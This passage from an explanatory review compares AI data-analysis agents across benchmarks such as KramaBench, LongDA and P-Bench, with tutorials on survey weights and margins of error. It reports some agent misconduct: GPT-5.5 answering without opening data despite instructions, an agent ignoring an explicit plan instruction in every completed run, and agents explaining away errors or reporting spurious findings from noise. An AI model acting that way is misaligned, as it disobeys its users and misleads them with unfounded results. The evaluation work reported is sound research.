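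The agent has to find the relevant files itself. The benchmark has about 1,700 files from 24 sources, divided among six subjects. The 12 astronomy tasks account for 1,556 of the files and the archaeology tasks for only five, so an agent usually has far fewer than 1,700 files to search. Only some of the material, such as the wildfire statistics and the data on reported fraud, resembles what a government portal holds.

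Lai and colleagues reported the first scores in June 2025. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored only 22% using DS-Guru, a simple harness that shows the model samples of each file and lets it correct its code a few times. Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues' *KRAMABENCH* (2026), the conference version, reports 55% for the best system, or 62% when given the right files. Finding the files therefore mattered less here than on the hard questions in CoDA-Bench.

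By October 2026, the strongest models scored far higher than this. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as plain agents, each working alone with tools for Python, database queries and files. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.4%, GPT-6 Astra 81.0% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 78.5%, all above the 77% that the paper cites as the human score.

| Subject | Tasks | Files | o3 in DS-Guru (2025) | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
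|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archaeology | 12 | 5 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Astronomy | 12 | 1,556 | 3.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Biomedicine | 9 | 7 | 9.0% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| Environment | 20 | 37 | 19.6% | 83.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Legal | 30 | 136 | 13.9% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Wildfire | 21 | 23 | 50.7% | 93.1% | 93.1% | 88.9% |

The three models have identical scores in archaeology, the subject with the fewest files, and again in astronomy. They may be failing the same tasks, either because those tasks are difficult or because the questions or expected answers are flawed.

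Models could also have been trained on some of the published findings. Lai and colleagues suspected this for the wildfire tasks, on which models did relatively well even when they were given only the file names. This isn't conclusive, because the models' code could still read the files. Memorised findings probably explain little of the new scores. Across the five benchmarks that Sourati and colleagues used, models answered correctly in only 7% of the runs in which they used no tools, compared with 44% of the runs in which they used one.

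The other four models did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 49.9%, GPT-5.4 36.5%, GPT-5.5 22.2% and GLM-4.7-Flash 21.0%. GPT-5.5's score is surprising because the model led the Data Agent Benchmark, where it scored 74% on ten questions adapted from KramaBench, even though Ma and colleagues had made the data messier. Sourati and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 replied without opening any data on 54% of the tasks across the five benchmarks, although the prompt told it to compute its answer. When they put it in a harness where a planner assigned the work and a verifier checked the results, its KramaBench score rose by about 45 points. The 22.2% therefore mainly reflects how GPT-5.5 behaved in one harness and is not a good estimate of how it would perform in Codex.

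In *OGDA*, Zhang, Tsang and colleagues (November 2026) published lower scores for three other recent models. In smolagents, an open-source harness for agents that write code, MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 57.8%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 56.4% and GPT-6-Luna 44.1%. Zhang, Tsang and colleagues allowed up to 30 steps per task, while Sourati and colleagues allowed 300. The lower limit is unlikely to explain the gap, since the agent running Opus 5.5 averaged fewer than four model calls per task. The studies have no model in common, so the gap could come from the models or from other differences between the harnesses.

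Earlier results also depended heavily on the harness. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) lists a score of 50.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in smolagents, more than twice the best DS-Guru score. In that paper's own system, GPT-4o scored 26.7%, partly because 40% of its runs crashed when its code did not follow the required format. On the other runs, it scored 44.4%.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

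The best results on DataGovBench (39%), the Data Agent Benchmark (57%) and KramaBench (82%) don't show that government tables are the hardest, because the benchmarks differ in what they give the agent, what they count as success and which models they tested.

| | DataGovBench | Data Agent Benchmark | KramaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Government files, mostly as published | Open datasets, damaged and split up | Files behind published findings |
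| What the agent receives | The right dataset and its documentation | The right databases, a description and hints | All files on the subject |
| Main score | Question sets with every part right | Replies that contain the right answer | Average task score, with partial credit |
| Best model | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39% | GPT-5.5, 57% | Claude Opus 5.5, 82% |

The choice of score alone can change which benchmark looks harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 39% on DataGovBench when scored by whole sets of questions, and 48% on the Data Agent Benchmark. When scored by individual questions, it got 53% on DataGovBench, which makes the Data Agent Benchmark look harder. The scoring rules also vary in strictness. DataGovBench requires an exact match for text answers, the Data Agent Benchmark accepts a reply that contains the right answer along with wrong statements, and KramaBench gives some credit for a number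 that is close.

One model's scores on two benchmarks don't reliably show which is harder if the harness also differs. GPT-5.5 scored 22% on KramaBench and 57% on the Data Agent Benchmark, but most of that difference seems to come from the harness. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 50% on both KramaBench and DataGovBench's individual questions, but this doesn't necessarily mean the two are equally difficult, because the model chose its own steps on one and followed a fixed sequence on the other.

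The benchmarks also selected their questions differently. DataGovBench removed questions that were easy for four older models, while the Data Agent Benchmark made ordinary questions harder by damaging the data. KramaBench did neither, but it used only published findings. None of the three drew a random sample of the questions that people ask about public data, so their scores don't estimate the chance that an agent will answer such a question correctly.

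DataGovBench is the closest match for a user with a single file from a government portal, but its results are the most out of date. On KramaBench, the best score for a plain agent rose from 50% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to 82% with Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026). The strongest current models would probably also do much better on DataGovBench than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered 53% of individual questions correctly.

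## How accurate are agents on official survey data?

An agent that works with survey microdata must weight the respondents as well as count them. A *survey weight* is the number of people in the population that one respondent stands for. Suppose a health survey has four respondents:

| Respondent | Health insurance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | 100 |
| B | No | 100 |
| C | Yes | 400 |
| D | Yes | 400 |

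Two of the four respondents, A and B, have no insurance, so a simple count gives 50%. But they represent only 200 of the 1,000 people in the population, so the estimated uninsured share is 20%. The weighted percentage is 100 × Σ(w × y) / Σ(w), where w is a respondent's weight and y is 1 for someone without insurance and 0 for anyone else. An agent that left out the weights would report 50%, which may look plausible.

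Weights vary partly because survey designers sample some small groups more heavily to get enough members to study, so each sampled member represents fewer people. Statisticians may also adjust the weights to account for people who did not respond and to match known features of the population, as West, Sakshaug and Aurelien (2016) explain in *How Big of a Problem is Analytic Error in Secondary Analyses*.

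### Finding the right weight, population and codes

Applying a survey weight takes about one line of code. Finding out which weight to use, which respondents to include and what the codes mean is harder, because this information is scattered across codebooks and technical reports that can run to hundreds of pages.

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews Americans and then examines many of them in a mobile clinic. *LongDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a run in which GPT-5, released in August 2025, used the survey's 2021–2023 data to answer nine questions about obesity in adults. GPT-5 found the column for body mass index in the body measurements codebook. It then searched the overview of the examination data for the word "weight" but found no matches. The separate demographics codebook listed two survey weights, one for the interview and one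 for the examination.

GPT-5 correctly chose the examination weights. The demographics file has 11,933 people, but the body measurements file has only 8,860, because some people gave an interview and skipped the examination. The interview weights make all 11,933 people together represent the population. Applying them to the 8,860 alone would leave part of the population unrepresented, and the obesity rate would be wrong if the people who skipped the examination differed in body weight from those who attended. The examination weights correct for this.

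The agent also had to select the right people. It kept adults aged 20 and over with a valid body mass index, merged five education codes into the question's three groups, and left out people whose education was unknown. To protect privacy, NHANES records everyone aged 80 or over as 80, although their average age is 85. This did not affect these questions, but an agent that averaged the age column would get a figure slightly too low.

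Other analyses of the same survey need other weights. *Comparative Performance of Fasting Insulin Resistance Surrogates for Questionnaire-Defined Osteoarthritis* (2026) used a third weight for blood tests that require fasting, since only some participants fasted. According to *CLARITE Facilitates the Quality Control and Analysis Process for EWAS*, the NHANES guidelines call for the weight of the smallest group when an analysis combines variables from several groups of participants. A comparison of fasting insulin with body mass index would therefore use the fasting weight.

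An analyst who combines several two-year rounds of the survey must also divide the weights by the number of rounds. An agent that pooled four rounds without doing this would report four times the correct number of people with diabetes, but its percentages would be unchanged, so checking them would not reveal the mistake.

### LongDA

Li and colleagues built LongDA to test whether agents can analyse official survey data. Its 505 questions come from 30 official publications about 17 US surveys run by six federal agencies. The agent receives the survey's data files and documentation but not the publication, whose figures are used as the correct answers. The documentation averages 263,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), or roughly 200,000 words, and the longest set exceeds 735,000 tokens. By Li and colleagues' count, questions in two other benchmarks come with much less text,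 about 160 tokens in InfiAgent-DABench and about 1,060 in DSBench.

The agent gets all the questions from one publication together, about 17 on average, so it can look up a variable once and reuse it. Each question specifies whether the answer should be a single number or a list such as [men, women], and includes any definitions the agent needs. The harness gives the agent up to 100 steps per publication to search the documents by keyword, read selected pages, keep notes and run Python.

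Li and colleagues measure success in two ways. *Coverage* is the share of questions for which the agent recorded an answer in the required form. A single number fails on coverage if the question asked for two, such as [men, women]. The *match rate* is the share of all questions for which the numbers were also close to the published ones, generally within 5%. The reported match rates do not correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 505, so lists with only some of the numbers right probably earned partial credit.

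A question without a valid answer cannot count as a match, so low coverage pulls the match rate down. Dividing the match rate by coverage gives an estimate of how often a model was right when it did answer in the required form, shown in the third column of figures:

| Model | Coverage | Match rate | Match rate among valid answers | Average steps per publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 69% | 76% | 6 |
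| GPT-5, high reasoning | 95% | 69% | 73% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67% | 53% | 79% | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 62% | 48% | 78% | 38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70% | 41% | 59% | 9 |
| Kimi K2 | 51% | 28% | 56% | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49% | 27% | 56% | 42 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 51% | 23% | 46% | 53 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 50% | 22% | 44% | 22 |
| GLM-4.7 | 27% | 19% | 71% | 81 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | 12% | 26% | 19 |

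DeepSeek-V3.2 trails GPT-5 by 16 percentage points overall because it recorded no valid answer for a third of the questions. Its valid answers were right about as often as GPT-5's. The difference is larger for GLM-4.7, whose match rate was 19% overall and 71% among its valid answers. Models with many missing answers may have answered mainly the easier questions, so their accuracy on valid answers doesn't show that they are as good at survey analysis as GPT-5.

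Users can see when an answer is missing but may not notice when one is wrong. GPT-5 gave valid but wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 34% for GPT-OSS-120B.

Many of the missing answers probably come from runs that reached the step limit. GLM-4.7 used an average of 81 of its 100 steps, and Li and colleagues saw GLM and Kimi models get stuck repeating the same text. GPT-5 needed only five or six steps because it put many keyword searches into one program. It made 1,704 searches, compared with 207 for DeepSeek-V3.2. When Li and colleagues removed the search tool, GPT-5's match rate fell by 11 points.

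More reasoning did not improve the models' scores. GPT-5 scored the same at its high reasoning setting, and DeepSeek did slightly worse in its thinking mode. Li and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is finding information in the documents, not logic. The obesity questions fit this conclusion, since the calculation was simple once GPT-5 had the right columns and survey weight.

It also suggests that GPT-5 benefited from already knowing NHANES. Its first searches, made before it had opened a codebook, were for exact column names, such as RIDAGEYR for age and DMDEDUC2 for education. The model must have learned these in training, from the large amount of published research and code that uses the survey. Nine of the 30 publications in LongDA are about NHANES. On a survey that few people have written about, an agent would have to find such names in the documentation, and could well be less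 accurate.

#### Differences between surveys and questions

Averaged over all the models, match rates were somewhat lower for surveys with longer documentation. However, models did comparatively well on the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, whose documentation is among the longest. Li and colleagues attribute this to the many ready-made variables in its public file. A ready-made variable combines a person's answers into a single column, so the agent only has to find the column and apply the survey weight. The relationship between length and accuracy is only suggestive, because it rests on 17 surveys and the average includes several weak models.

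Lists were consistently harder than single numbers, and 284 of the 505 questions ask for a list. To produce a list, the agent has to do a separate calculation for each group and return the results in the right order.

Some questions in LongDA don't involve weights. Seven of the 17 surveys collect data from universities or governments. One question asks for the total revenue of US state governments in 2021. That survey covers every state, so there is no sample to weight, but the agent must work out which item codes make up "revenue". The 69% therefore measures accuracy in working with survey documentation in general, and accuracy on weighted estimates could be higher or lower.

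LongDA's instructions also tell the agent to apply sampling weights where the survey design requires them, and suggest that it write down which weight to use. Someone who asks a chatbot for the uninsured rate is unlikely to add such a reminder. LongDA therefore measures how often agents find and use the right weight when told to look for one, but not how often they would look for one without a reminder.

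GPT-5 is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, and scores on KramaBench, which also draws on published findings, rose sharply over about the same period. A current model would therefore probably exceed 69% on LongDA.

### Mathematica's test

*Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026), a position paper from the policy-research company Mathematica, describes a smaller test on a single survey. Dotter and Shao wrote 35 questions about the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey, and computed validated answers from its public microdata. The models wrote Python, ran it on the data and could revise it after seeing the results.

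Some questions were descriptive, requiring a figure about the population, such as the share of adults in a state who have no health insurance. Others were causal, requiring an estimate of how much one thing changed another, such as how much a new state programme reduced that share. The survey records only what happened, so it can't show this effect directly. An analyst might compare the change in states that adopted the programme with the change in states that didn't. If the uninsured share fell from 20% to 12% in the adopting states and from 18% to 15% elsewhere, the estimated effect is a fall of 5 percentage points (8 minus 3). This estimate is valid only if the two groups of states would have followed the same trend without the programme.

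In a blog post about the paper, Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) report that the models got between 75% and 92% of the descriptive tasks right when they could run code. Results on the causal tasks varied even more between models. ChatGPT 5.1 got all the causal tasks right, but not all the population estimates.

This order is surprising because causal analysis is usually harder. The prompts may explain it. Dotter and Shao found that structured prompts were critical to reliable results, and a prompt that specifies the comparison leaves the model little to decide. ChatGPT 5.1's agreement with Mathematica's estimate shows that it could carry out the analysis, but not that it could judge whether the assumption about trends was reasonable.

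There are also only 35 tasks. If half of them were causal, a model that failed one causal task in ten would still get a perfect score on those tasks about one time in six. The gap between 75% and 92% on the descriptive tasks is at most six tasks, which is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

#### The runs without data

Dotter and Shao also ran every question without giving the models the data or letting them execute code. They did this to check for *data leakage*, which here means that a model learned the answers in training. This could have happened because the American Community Survey and thousands of tables and articles based on it are public.

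The models did much worse without the data. Nigenda and colleagues report that the errors were often large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusion. So the models' accuracy with code came largely from analysing the data.

The check does not rule out that memory could still help a model that has the data, for example by helping it recall what a column means or suspect a wrong result. This help is useful to someone working with this survey but may not be available for an obscure one.

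Li and colleagues did not run such a check on LongDA. LongDA's answers come from published reports, some of them about data from 2019 and 2020, which GPT-5 could easily have seen. Adding a small check would take little work, since it needs only the questions.

#### How far the two results agree

The scores of up to 92% in Mathematica's test and 69% in LongDA do not necessarily conflict, because Mathematica's models worked with one well-known survey in a controlled workflow, while those in LongDA had to search the documentation of 17 surveys. Both studies suggest that documentation is a main source of difficulty. Nigenda and colleagues found that poorly labelled variables and ambiguous metadata lowered accuracy across the models they tested.

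Like the benchmarks of portal data, these two tests did not use random samples of real questions, and the agent received the right files in both. NORC's *Measuring Large Language Model Understanding of Federal Statistical Data*, a project on how to test models with US government data, recommends a balance of questions about finding, obtaining and using data, from both casual and experienced users. One of its example questions is how often an agency updates a dataset.

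### The margin of error

LongDA scores only the estimates themselves and has no questions about standard errors or confidence intervals. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a strong score would not imply full competence in survey analysis. Mathematica lists filtering, weighting and causal inference among the skills its test measures, but not standard errors.

A survey estimate depends on who was sampled, so another sample would have given a slightly different figure. The *standard error* measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample. A 95% *confidence interval* extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, and that distance is the *margin of error*.

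An agent could get two survey percentages right and still mislead its user about whether the rate had changed, if it ignores the margins of error. Suppose a survey finds that 20% of people were uninsured last year and 22% are this year. If each figure has a margin of error of 2.5 points, the margin on the difference is about 3.5 points, so the rise could easily be chance. If each margin were half a point, the same rise would be clear evidence of a change.

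An agent can use the right weights and still get the wrong standard error. The four respondents at the start stand for 1,000 people. If an agent passes their weights to a function that expects counts of how often each row occurs, the function will treat the sample as 1,000 people and return a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Because the weights are unequal, the sample is effectively even smaller than four people. A standard approximation for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σ(w²), gives 1,000,000 / 340,000, or about 2.9 people. The margin of error is then around 46 points, which makes the estimate nearly worthless. Both calculations give an estimate of 20%, so a test like LongDA would mark both as correct.

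The margin of error also depends on how the office draws its sample. To save travel, many offices first choose a set of areas and then interview several households in each. Neighbours tend to have similar incomes or insurance, so ten households on one street provide less information than ten scattered across the country. A formula that ignores this usually gives too small a margin.

Survey offices give analysts two main ways to account for the design. NHANES includes columns that identify each respondent's *stratum*, the part of the population from which the office drew a separate sample, and sampling area. Statistical software can use these columns to calculate the standard error. Other surveys supply *replicate weights*, extra columns of weights that imitate the effect of drawing different samples. The American Community Survey has 80 of them. The analyst computes the estimate once with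 the main weight and 80 more times with the replicates, then measures how far the 80 results lie from the main one:

standard error = √( (4/80) × Σ(replicate estimate − main estimate)² )

An agent could write this calculation in a few lines, but as with the weights, it needs the documentation to find out that the columns exist and which formula to use with them.

West and colleagues found that researchers often make errors such as ignoring the sample design when they analyse survey data. They reviewed 145 publications that analysed three US surveys of scientists and engineers, two of which (the National Survey of College Graduates and the Survey of Doctorate Recipients) are also in LongDA. An earlier review of 100 articles on health surveys had suggested that such errors were common. In West and colleagues' own example analyses, these errors led to substantially biased estimates and to standard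 errors that did not reflect the design.

Limited access to replicate weights may have been one reason. At the time, the public files for these surveys contained the main weights, but users had to request the replicate weights separately. An agent with only such a file could produce a correct estimate but could not compute its standard error from replicates. It should then tell the user so, or use one of the agency's alternatives, such as an online tool that calculated correct standard errors. Models are also trained on published research, so they may have learned some of the practices that West and colleagues criticise.

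No published test seems to score the standard errors that agents compute from microdata. The closest is a test of whether a model explains the uncertainty in figures that the Census Bureau has already published. Webb (2026), in *Pragmatics*, asked a model 39 questions about Census data under three conditions. In the first, the model could only retrieve the data. In the second, it also received passages that a search had selected from 354 pages of the Bureau's handbooks. In the third, it received notes from a set of 36 short pieces of expert guidance drawn from the same pages.

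According to one of the notes, an estimate is generally too uncertain for most purposes if its standard error is more than 40% of the estimate. The Bureau publishes 90% margins of error, so dividing a margin by 1.645 gives the standard error. Suppose a small county has a published poverty rate of 12% with a margin of 9 points. The standard error is about 5.5 points, or 46% of the estimate, so an adviser should warn the user against relying on that rate.

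In a draft of the paper, *Pragmatics as Point-of-Decision Expert Judgment for Federal Statistical Data*, Webb identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Three other language models compared the answers in pairs and judged which was better on accuracy, completeness, uncertainty, clarity and avoiding harmful misreadings. The expert notes helped most with uncertainty, where the average gain over the model without guidance was 1.35 times the standard deviation of the gains across questions, compared with 0.54 for accuracy. With the handbook passages, the gain on uncertainty was only 0.42.

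The overall gain from the notes was larger on the 15 ordinary questions than on the 24 chosen to be difficult, such as those about small areas, which is the opposite of what Webb expected. The unaided model therefore seems to leave out or mishandle uncertainty routinely, not only in unusual cases.

The model seldom misreported numbers. An automatic check compared the figures in its answers with the data it had retrieved, and in every condition at least 98.9% of the claims the check could fully verify were accurate. The conditions differed mainly in the information the model gave users about those numbers.

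The judges only compared answers with one another, so the test does not measure how often the unaided model's account of uncertainty was wrong. The test also used margins of error that the Bureau's statisticians had already calculated. An agent working with microdata would have to calculate them itself, using the right weights and sample design, before it could warn the user about uncertainty.

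## Can agents choose valid methods and report sound findings?

An agent has little choice about how to count a county's vaccinations. But to find out whether vaccination reduced hospital admissions, it must choose a statistical method, and code that runs without error can still use the wrong one. The agent might treat region codes as quantities, leave out a factor that affects both vaccination and admissions, or rely on an assumption that the data does not meet.

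Suppose a file lists the parks in six places and last month's burglaries:

| Place | Parks | Burglaries |
|---|---|---|
| Town A | 1 | 3 |
| Town B | 2 | 5 |
| Town C | 3 | 1 |
| Town D | 4 | 4 |
| Town E | 5 | 2 |
| City F | 20 | 20 |

A user asks whether parks and burglaries are related across five towns and one city. The ordinary linear correlation is 0.95, on a scale from −1 to 1, with a p-value of about 0.004. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. But this result depends entirely on the city, since the correlation among the five towns alone is −0.3. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is 0.26 for all six places, which is far from significant.

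The city probably has more parks and more burglaries because more people live there. That makes population a *confounder*, something that affects both quantities, and the agent should have compared rates per resident.

### Choosing a statistical test

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this mistake. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the share of cancer cells in the sample. It identified a few extreme values but still used linear regression, and reported a highly significant relationship. A rank-based test found no significant relationship.

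The case comes from their benchmark, P-Bench, which has 425 tasks built from economics papers, cancer studies and teaching datasets. Most of the tasks use public data. The agent receives a research question, a dataset and a description, but no method. It must write code in R, a language for statistics, then report a p-value and say whether the result is significant. Miao and colleagues took the correct answers from a rerun of each original analysis. They classed 222 tasks as hard, either because the method's assumptions need careful checking or because they had deliberately added problems to the data.

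Each answer received two scores. The looser score required only the right conclusion about statistical significance, while the stricter one also required a p-value close to the reference. For example, if the reference was 0.03, a p-value from about 0.008 to 0.05 met the stricter standard.

| Model | Easy: right conclusion | Easy: close p-value too | Hard: right conclusion | Hard: close p-value too |
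|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% | 46.1% | 58.4% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |

An agent guessing at random would reach the right conclusion about half the time, so 58.3% on the hard tasks is poor. GPT-5.4 also reached the right conclusion nearly twice as often as it met the stricter standard, which suggests that many of its right conclusions came from a different analysis.

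A different analysis can still be valid. Miao and colleagues accept that several methods may be defensible for the same task, and human analysts often disagree about methods. The stricter score therefore probably understates how often GPT-5.4's analysis was sound, while the looser one overstates it.

Miao and colleagues trained a small model, Fisher-R1-14B, on simulated datasets with known answers. It did better than GPT-5.4 on the hard tasks, so a lack of suitable training seems to explain at least some of the failures. They also examined the 213 failures of a version half its size. In 78 of them, it set up the wrong statistical model or study design, including 29 where it chose the wrong method outright. In another 65, it mishandled problems in the data, and in 36 it failed to complete the task properly. They found no case in which it set up the analysis correctly and then miscalculated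 the p-value.

*StatABench* is closer to a statistics exam. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 404 questions on 18 topics, some of them from textbooks and older benchmarks such as StatQA, in which models chose a method but did not run it. For questions with data, the models called ready-made statistical functions instead of writing their own code. GPT-5.1 got 68.6% of all the questions right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 66.3%. The models sometimes misread a p-value or chose the wrong function, such as one that detects outliers when the question required comparing the spread of two groups.

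Zhu and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to statistical ability. They blamed statistical errors for 74% of DeepSeek-V3's failures on 38 questions that Qwen2.5-72B got right. But the harness had a large effect too. On the 198 questions with data, DeepSeek-V3 scored 53.5% in the basic harness, slightly below Qwen's 57.1%. In another harness, CrewAI, DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.4% and Qwen 76.3%. A model can evidently make a statistical error in one harness that it would avoid in another.

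The questions are also harder than a random selection from the same sources, because the researchers rewrote any question that two older models both answered correctly. They generally kept the new version only if at least one of those models then got it wrong.

### One clinical analysis, repeated

A benchmark that scores only the final answer can miss an invalid method that happens to give a similar result. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (September 2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues compared an agent's code with a published analysis. They used public records from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on 7,802 eyes treated with injections for a disease that damages central vision. The data and code released with an earlier study gave them reference results.

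Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, as an ordinary chat, a coding tool that runs programs on the user's computer, and a more autonomous assistant called Cowork. Each form attempted each of three tasks three times, for 27 runs in total. In one task, the agent only proposed research questions. In another, it received three outcomes to study, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the last, it carried out a detailed plan that the researchers supplied.

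One outcome was how long an eye took to reach 70 letters on an eye chart. The original study analysed it with two standard methods, the Kaplan–Meier method and a Cox model. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the time until an event and allows for patients whose records end before it happens. A Cox model estimates how a factor changes the rate of the event, expressed as a *hazard ratio*. In the original study, eyes that started with five more letters of vision reached 70 letters at a 43% higher rate (a hazard ratio of 1.434).

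The agent planned well. It chose both methods in all nine of its plans, and two reviewers gave its research questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance. The 17 completed analyses gave almost identical Kaplan–Meier results, with a median of 2.03 or 2.04 years to reach 70 letters. The agent nearly always copied numbers correctly from its code's output into its text.

**The Cox models were much less reliable.** The researchers' plan told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the model and explained why, but the agent included it in all eight completed runs. The longer an eye goes without reaching the target, the more injections it tends to receive, so the count is partly a result of the outcome that the model is meant to explain. In four of the runs, the hazard ratio was between 1.22 and 1.26. Those figures look as plausible as 1.43, and the plan doesn't reveal the mistake,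 so a reader would have to check the model's formula in the code to find it.

When the agent wrote its own plan, seven of the nine runs left out 184 of the 5,978 eyes that the original study had used for this outcome, because the code used a strict inequality, such as "more than", and the original had included the boundary value. All six runs in the chat and the coding tool made this error, so a user who repeated the analysis in either one to check it would have got the same wrong count.

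The agent also failed to test its models' assumptions. A Cox model normally assumes that a factor changes the rate by the same proportion throughout follow-up, but none of the runs tested this and only one mentioned it. The original study had the same weakness. Several of its main variables violated the assumption, and its code treated eyes from the same patient as unrelated. An agent could therefore match the published result exactly and still use an invalid method. When Wu and colleagues later told the agent to run diagnostic checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs, so explicit instructions helped here, as structured prompts did in Mathematica's test.

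In one Cowork run, a faulty model would look better than the correct one to a non-expert. The agent's code divided the patients' follow-up into far too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This raised the model's concordance, a measure of how well it predicts which patients reach the outcome sooner, from 0.749 to 0.867. The agent also found that eyes with better initial vision kept good vision for a shorter time. It called this paradoxical and explained it away instead of looking for a mistake. Someone new to the subject could easily have accepted the explanation, though an eye doctor might well have questioned the result.

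Another run concluded that one drug was better than another at helping eyes reach 70 letters on an eye chart, although the original study found no such difference. A clinician rated eight of the 17 written summaries satisfactory on every criterion and found clinically meaningful errors in two.

The study covers one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned, so these counts do not measure how often such errors occur with other models or datasets. Without any files, the model could give the published figure of 5,978 eyes, possibly by searching the web, but seven of its analyses still reported 5,794, so memory does not explain the successful runs.

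Wu and colleagues recommend that an expert check the code, but the agent may influence the expert. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned preferences to agents, such as which outcome to measure or how to weight the data. Expert analysts who worked with the agents followed these preferences in 86% of their choices. This suggests that experts might not question an agent's choice unless they have a specific reason to. It does not show that they would accept an invalid method, because many of the options may have been defensible.

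### Findings that nobody asked for

A user may also give an agent a dataset and ask what is interesting in it. The agent then chooses the question and the method, and the risk of a false finding rises with each comparison it makes. If the data contain no real relationships, an agent that makes 20 independent comparisons at the 0.05 level has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰).

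Kucharski's *The era of the statisticAIn?* describes Claude analysing a dataset that was pure noise. Claude reported that the link between screen time and physical activity differed between occupations, gave plausible explanations for this spurious pattern, and concluded that efforts to reduce inactivity should take people's jobs into account.

DataGovBench includes a test of this kind of open-ended analysis. Hasegawa and colleagues chose six government datasets that came with official reports, including surveys of radon in Canadian homes, buildings in Boston and weight-loss surgery in California. They extracted 56 findings from the reports, using a language model to help with those written as continuous text. The agents received the data without a question and produced 12 findings and a summary for each dataset. GPT-4o compared each official finding with the most similar one from the agent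 and scored the match from 0 to 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, with 0.34 per finding in one harness and 0.45 per summary in another. To check the scoring method, Hasegawa and colleagues showed three people 50 pairs of agent findings and asked which finding in each pair was closer to the official one. Their judgements correlated with the scores at 0.67, which is reasonable agreement, but the scores could still be wrong for many individual findings.

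GPT-4o also rated 280 matched findings from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The agents usually found the right topic but less often made the same argument or named the same places and groups. No finding scored 3 or higher for matching the official figures.

Hasegawa and colleagues conclude that the agents cannot calculate and present specific figures accurately. The ratings don't establish this, because an agent may calculate a correct figure that differs from the one in the official finding. According to the radon report, 23.7% of the Manitoba homes tested were above the safety guideline. One agent reported 23.67%, the same result before rounding, but the scoring paired its finding with a statement about Ontario, so the figure did not count as a match.

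An official report includes only a few of the many findings that a large dataset can support, so a finding that is missing from the report may still be true and useful. The scores measure how often agents' findings match those in the reports, and a low score does not mean that the agents' findings were false.

However, this does not show that the extra findings were sound. To find out, someone would have to recalculate each one from the data, check that the method was valid and ask a specialist whether the result was worth knowing. Claude's explanations of random noise are a good reason to do these checks before trusting an agent's findings.

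### Recovering published findings

An agent given a specific question has less freedom in what to report, so its answer is easier to score. The Allen Institute for AI and its partners built *DiscoveryBench* (2024) on this principle. Its 264 tasks come from more than 20 published papers, many of which use public sources such as the US National Longitudinal Surveys and World Bank data. Its builders needed up to 90 hours per dataset to reproduce results from well-known public sources, and about 30% of these attempts failed.

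The researchers divided each finding into a context (such as a place or group of people), a set of variables and a relationship between them, then hid one of these and wrote a question about it. For example, one paper found that socioeconomic status had a larger effect on completing college for women than for men. The agent receives the data and must say how the effect differs between women and men.

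A language model scores the answer. For a finding with a single claim, the calculation is:

score = 100 × context match × variable match × relationship match

Suppose an agent gets the context right (1), names two of the three variables and no wrong ones (0.8), and describes the relationship correctly but too broadly (0.5). Its score is 100 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40. If it gets the context wrong, its score is zero even if the rest is correct.

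In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published scores for three recent models on the 239 test tasks. They compared their own harness, OGDA, with five others, including smolagents. OGDA first works out how the columns in different files are related.

| Model | Score in smolagents | Score in OGDA | Context match in OGDA | Variable match in OGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 17.2 | 33.8 | 79.5 |
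| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 11.7 | 17.1 | 31.7 | 79.6 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 8.8 | 13.4 | 26.6 | 83.9 |

Scores ranged from 6 to 17 out of 100 across all the harnesses. The same three models scored 44% to 58% on KramaBench in smolagents. None is among the strongest models of late 2026, but that alone is unlikely to explain such low scores across the harnesses.

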